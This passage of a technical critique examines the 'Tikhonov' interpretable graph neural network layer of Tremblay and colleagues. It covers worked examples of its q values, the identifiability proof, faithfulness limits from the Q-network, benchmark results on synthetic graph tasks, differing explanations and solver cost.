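For the two-node graph with p(λ) = 0.1 + 0.4λ, q₁ = 10 and q₂ = 0.1, the matrix p(L) has rows (0.5, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.5), and R is as follows:

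| Output at | Weight on node 1's feature | Weight on node 2's feature |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 0.977 | 0.007 |
| Node 2 | 0.651 | 0.171 |

Node 1 keeps its own value, and node 2 takes most of its value from node 1. With the decreasing polynomial 0.9 − 0.4λ and the same q values, the 0.651 becomes −0.651, so node 2 moves towards the negative of node 1's value. A reader therefore needs both q and the polynomial p to tell how one node affects another.

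A node's q is also hard to interpret without the q values of the other nodes. If q₁ falls to 0.1 as well, node 2's weights change to 0.2 on node 1 and 0.3 on itself. Node 2 now depends more on its own feature than on node 1's, even though q₂ hasn't changed.

### What the proof guarantees

Tremblay and colleagues prove that, for a fixed p, different q values always give a different R. The proof inverts R:

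R⁻¹ = I + Q⁻¹p(L)

If Q₁ and Q₂ gave the same R, then (Q₁⁻¹ − Q₂⁻¹)p(L) would be zero. But p(L) is invertible because p is always positive, so Q₁ and Q₂ must be equal. If p can vary too, R stays the same only when p and all the q values are multiplied by the same number. This leaves far less undetermined than in ShareGNN, but whether a q of 0.1 is small depends on p.

A different R can still give the same output for a particular graph. In the two-node example with the increasing p, the features (1, 3.5) give the output (1, 1.25) for any q₁. Node 1's feature already equals the value that its neighbour would give it, so the weight q₁ gives that feature doesn't affect the output. A heatmap could show node 1 as relying entirely on its own feature or entirely on the graph, with the same prediction. An exact match like this is rare, but the training signal for qᵢ is proportional to xᵢ − zᵢ, so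 it is weak wherever xᵢ and zᵢ are close.

### Faithful to one step or to the whole model

The q values are faithful to the propagation step because R uses exactly these numbers. But another GNN, the Q-network, computes them from the whole graph and all its features. The Q-network can be arbitrarily deep, and its weights are as hard to read as those of any other GNN. The q values therefore show what the layer does with the features, but not why the Q-network produced those values.

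In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) described the same difficulty for a model that looks like a linear regression, f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx, but computes its coefficients θ with a neural network. Without further constraints, they write, this model is no more interpretable than any deep network. For instance, it could set θ₁ = f(x)/x₁ and the other coefficients to zero, which puts the whole prediction into the first coefficient. They added a penalty, absent from the Tikhonov layer, that keeps the coefficients nearly constant for similar inputs.

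The Q-network could also encode the label in the q values. Suppose every node has the feature 1, and the Q-network sets every q to 1,000 for one class and to 0.001 for the other. On the two-node graph with the increasing p, the output is about 0.9999 for the first class and 0.0099 for the second, so the classifier only has to check whether it exceeds 0.5. The heatmap would describe the propagation exactly but would not show how the Q-network told the classes apart.

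Tremblay and colleagues argue that their design avoids the degenerate explanations of self-explaining networks because it has no detached subgraph that a classifier could treat as a code. They also grant that the Q-network may learn shortcuts or label-encoding patterns. This concession seems more important than the argument, because Azzolin and colleagues had already observed that networks can encode the label in the relevance scores even when the highlighted subgraph is uninformative. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) attribute such codes to training the part that selects the evidence together with the part that predicts from it, and the Tikhonov model trains all its parts together. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues instead train a predictor to work with any subset of the input.

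Prototype networks have a similar gap. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that these networks' explanations are faithful to the prototypes by construction, but lose this guarantee when the network translates them back into nodes and edges. In many of their tests, the resulting subgraphs were no more faithful than random subgraphs of the same size.

Deletion tests can separate the two kinds of faithfulness. In the two-neighbour example, suppose A and B each have feature 1 and q = 10, and v has feature 0 and q = 0.1. With the increasing p, the output at v is 0.92 with both edges, 0.65 with one and 0 with none. This calculation tests only the layer, because the q values stay fixed when an edge is deleted. Testing the whole model requires running the Q-network again on the smaller graph, where it may give v a different q. The q values also don't show whether A is redundant, because that depends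 on the cut-off for a yes. Either edge is enough at a cut-off of 0.5, while both are needed at 0.8, but the heatmap is the same in both cases.

### Results on artificial graphs

Tremblay and colleagues tested the layer only on artificial graphs. They judged the explanations by eye and reported no faithfulness scores. In Colors-3, the network counts green nodes. Two other tasks come from *Bermuda Triangles* (Tolmachev, Sakai and colleagues, 2021). In one, the network decides whether two groups of four fully linked nodes are at least four steps apart. In the other, it decides whether a graph contains exactly one triangle or none. In the diameter task, from *Can You Hear Me Now?* (Miglior, Tolloso and colleagues, 2025), the network predicts the longest shortest-path distance in a graph, and the true values range from 17 to 40.

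| Task | Tikhonov, average of five runs | Tikhonov, run shown | Other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors-3, accuracy | 100% | 100% | – |
| Clique distance, accuracy | 99.9% | 100% | GIN 97% |
| Triangles, accuracy | 95% | 99.4% | GIN 74.1%, GAT 94.1%, Transformer 100% |
| Diameter, average error | 1.20 | 1.17 | GIN 1.63, A-DGN 1.15, SWAN 1.12, GRIT 1.01 |

The accuracy is good but not exceptional. For Triangles, Tremblay and colleagues compare their best run with the GAT's average over ten splits, and the gap nearly disappears when both figures are averages. However, the GAT also received each node's degree and an identifying number. Without them it scored 50%, so their model's 95% from identical node features is a real improvement. For the diameter, they place their result between the best deep GNN, with an error of about 1.6, and the best transformer. They leave out A-DGN and SWAN, two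 GNNs designed for long distances, which had smaller errors in the tests by Miglior and colleagues.

On Colors-3, the layer learned large q values everywhere, which is correct because the task doesn't depend on the links. The green nodes had even larger values than the rest, which Tremblay and colleagues call striking. But the colour scale runs from 10 to over a million, and the layer already leaves features almost unchanged at a q of 1,000. Much of the contrast therefore barely affects the output. Other trained models had values above 1,000 everywhere, with no clear relation to the green nodes, and also solved the task.

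In the clique task, q was low for nodes on the path between the two groups and high for nodes in the groups. Tremblay and colleagues infer that the groups act as anchors and that the values spreading between them show how far apart they are. In the triangle task, q was small almost everywhere except at the triangle's corners.

Tolmachev and colleagues had made shortcuts harder in both tasks by training a simple classifier on node degrees and the numbers of nodes and edges, then keeping mostly graphs that it sometimes misclassified. Before this filtering, the classifier was right for 87% of the triangle graphs. The filtering makes it more likely that the Tikhonov model detects the triangle itself. However, the Q-network must already have detected the triangle to give its corners different values. It had 20 layers in this experiment, so most of the detection happened in the part of the model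 that nobody can interpret.

Every node has the same feature in the clique and triangle tasks, and the features in the diameter task are random numbers, so a large q in these tasks can only mark a node's position. This also contradicts the simplest reading of a large q, that the node's own features drive the prediction.

The best evidence comes from random graphs where the researchers control how much information the links and the features carry. Each graph has 100 nodes in two equal communities and an average degree of 10. The strength of the link signal is λ (here not an eigenvalue). At λ = 1, the probability of a link is about 0.13 within a community and 0.07 between communities. The strength of the feature signal is μ/√γ. In very large graphs, it is possible to recover the communities better than by chance only if

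λ² + μ²/γ > 1

If both strengths are 0.8, for example, the two signals are enough together but not alone, because their squares sum to 1.28, which is above 1. The network had to distinguish such graphs from ones with randomly rewired links and uninformative features. Its accuracy was at chance below the threshold and was high everywhere above it except where λ was just over 1 and the features were weak.

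The median q was large when the features carried the signal, small when the links did, and intermediate when both contributed. This supports using q to see whether a model relies more on features or links overall. It doesn't test whether a single node's q is meaningful, because each median covers all nodes in all graphs.

### Different explanations of the same task

Tremblay and colleagues found a second explanation for the triangle task that reverses the first, with low q values at the triangle's corners and high values at the other nodes. Average accuracy was again 95%, and the best run reached 99.5%. Someone who read high q as importance would highlight the triangle in one model and everything except the triangle in the other.

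Besides giving the second model different random starting weights, Tremblay and colleagues fixed its p close to λ/2 instead of learning it, raised its hidden dimension (the number of values the layer computes for each node) from 8 to 16, and changed its pooling. They consider the two explanations equally valid, which is reasonable if each only has to describe its own model's propagation.

The diameter task also had two explanations. In the first, nodes at the edges of the graph have high values and interior nodes have low ones. The second has a curve that penalises both high and low frequencies. Tremblay and colleagues admit that the second is harder to understand, but it was more accurate, with an average error of 1.12 compared with 1.20 for the first.

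Tremblay and colleagues trained five networks with different random seeds for most tasks but show only the best one's q values, so it is unclear how much the explanation varies with the seed. Counting the equally good models wouldn't settle this, because *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found, on tabular and image data, that a larger set of near-optimal models doesn't necessarily mean less agreement between their explanations. Tremblay and colleagues suggest adding a term to the loss that favours some explanations over others.

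### Computing cost

Calculating R exactly takes a lot of computation for large graphs, so the layer solves (p(L) + Q)z = Qx iteratively with preconditioned conjugate gradients. Each step takes about as much computation as K passes over the edges, where K is the degree of p. With K = 5 and the usual limit of 30 steps, one Tikhonov layer needs up to 150 passes, while a GCN layer needs one. Training requires a second solve of the same size to compute the gradients, and the Q-network adds more computation.

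Long distances make this worse. In the diameter task, the best results came from the highest step limit tested, 50, and the solver always reached that limit before meeting its very strict accuracy target. Its output therefore only approximated Rx, so the proof about R applied only approximately to what the network computed. Random walks on the graph could approximate Rx with computation proportional to the number of nodes, but so far only for p(L) = L, so the network would use a fixed curve instead of learning one.
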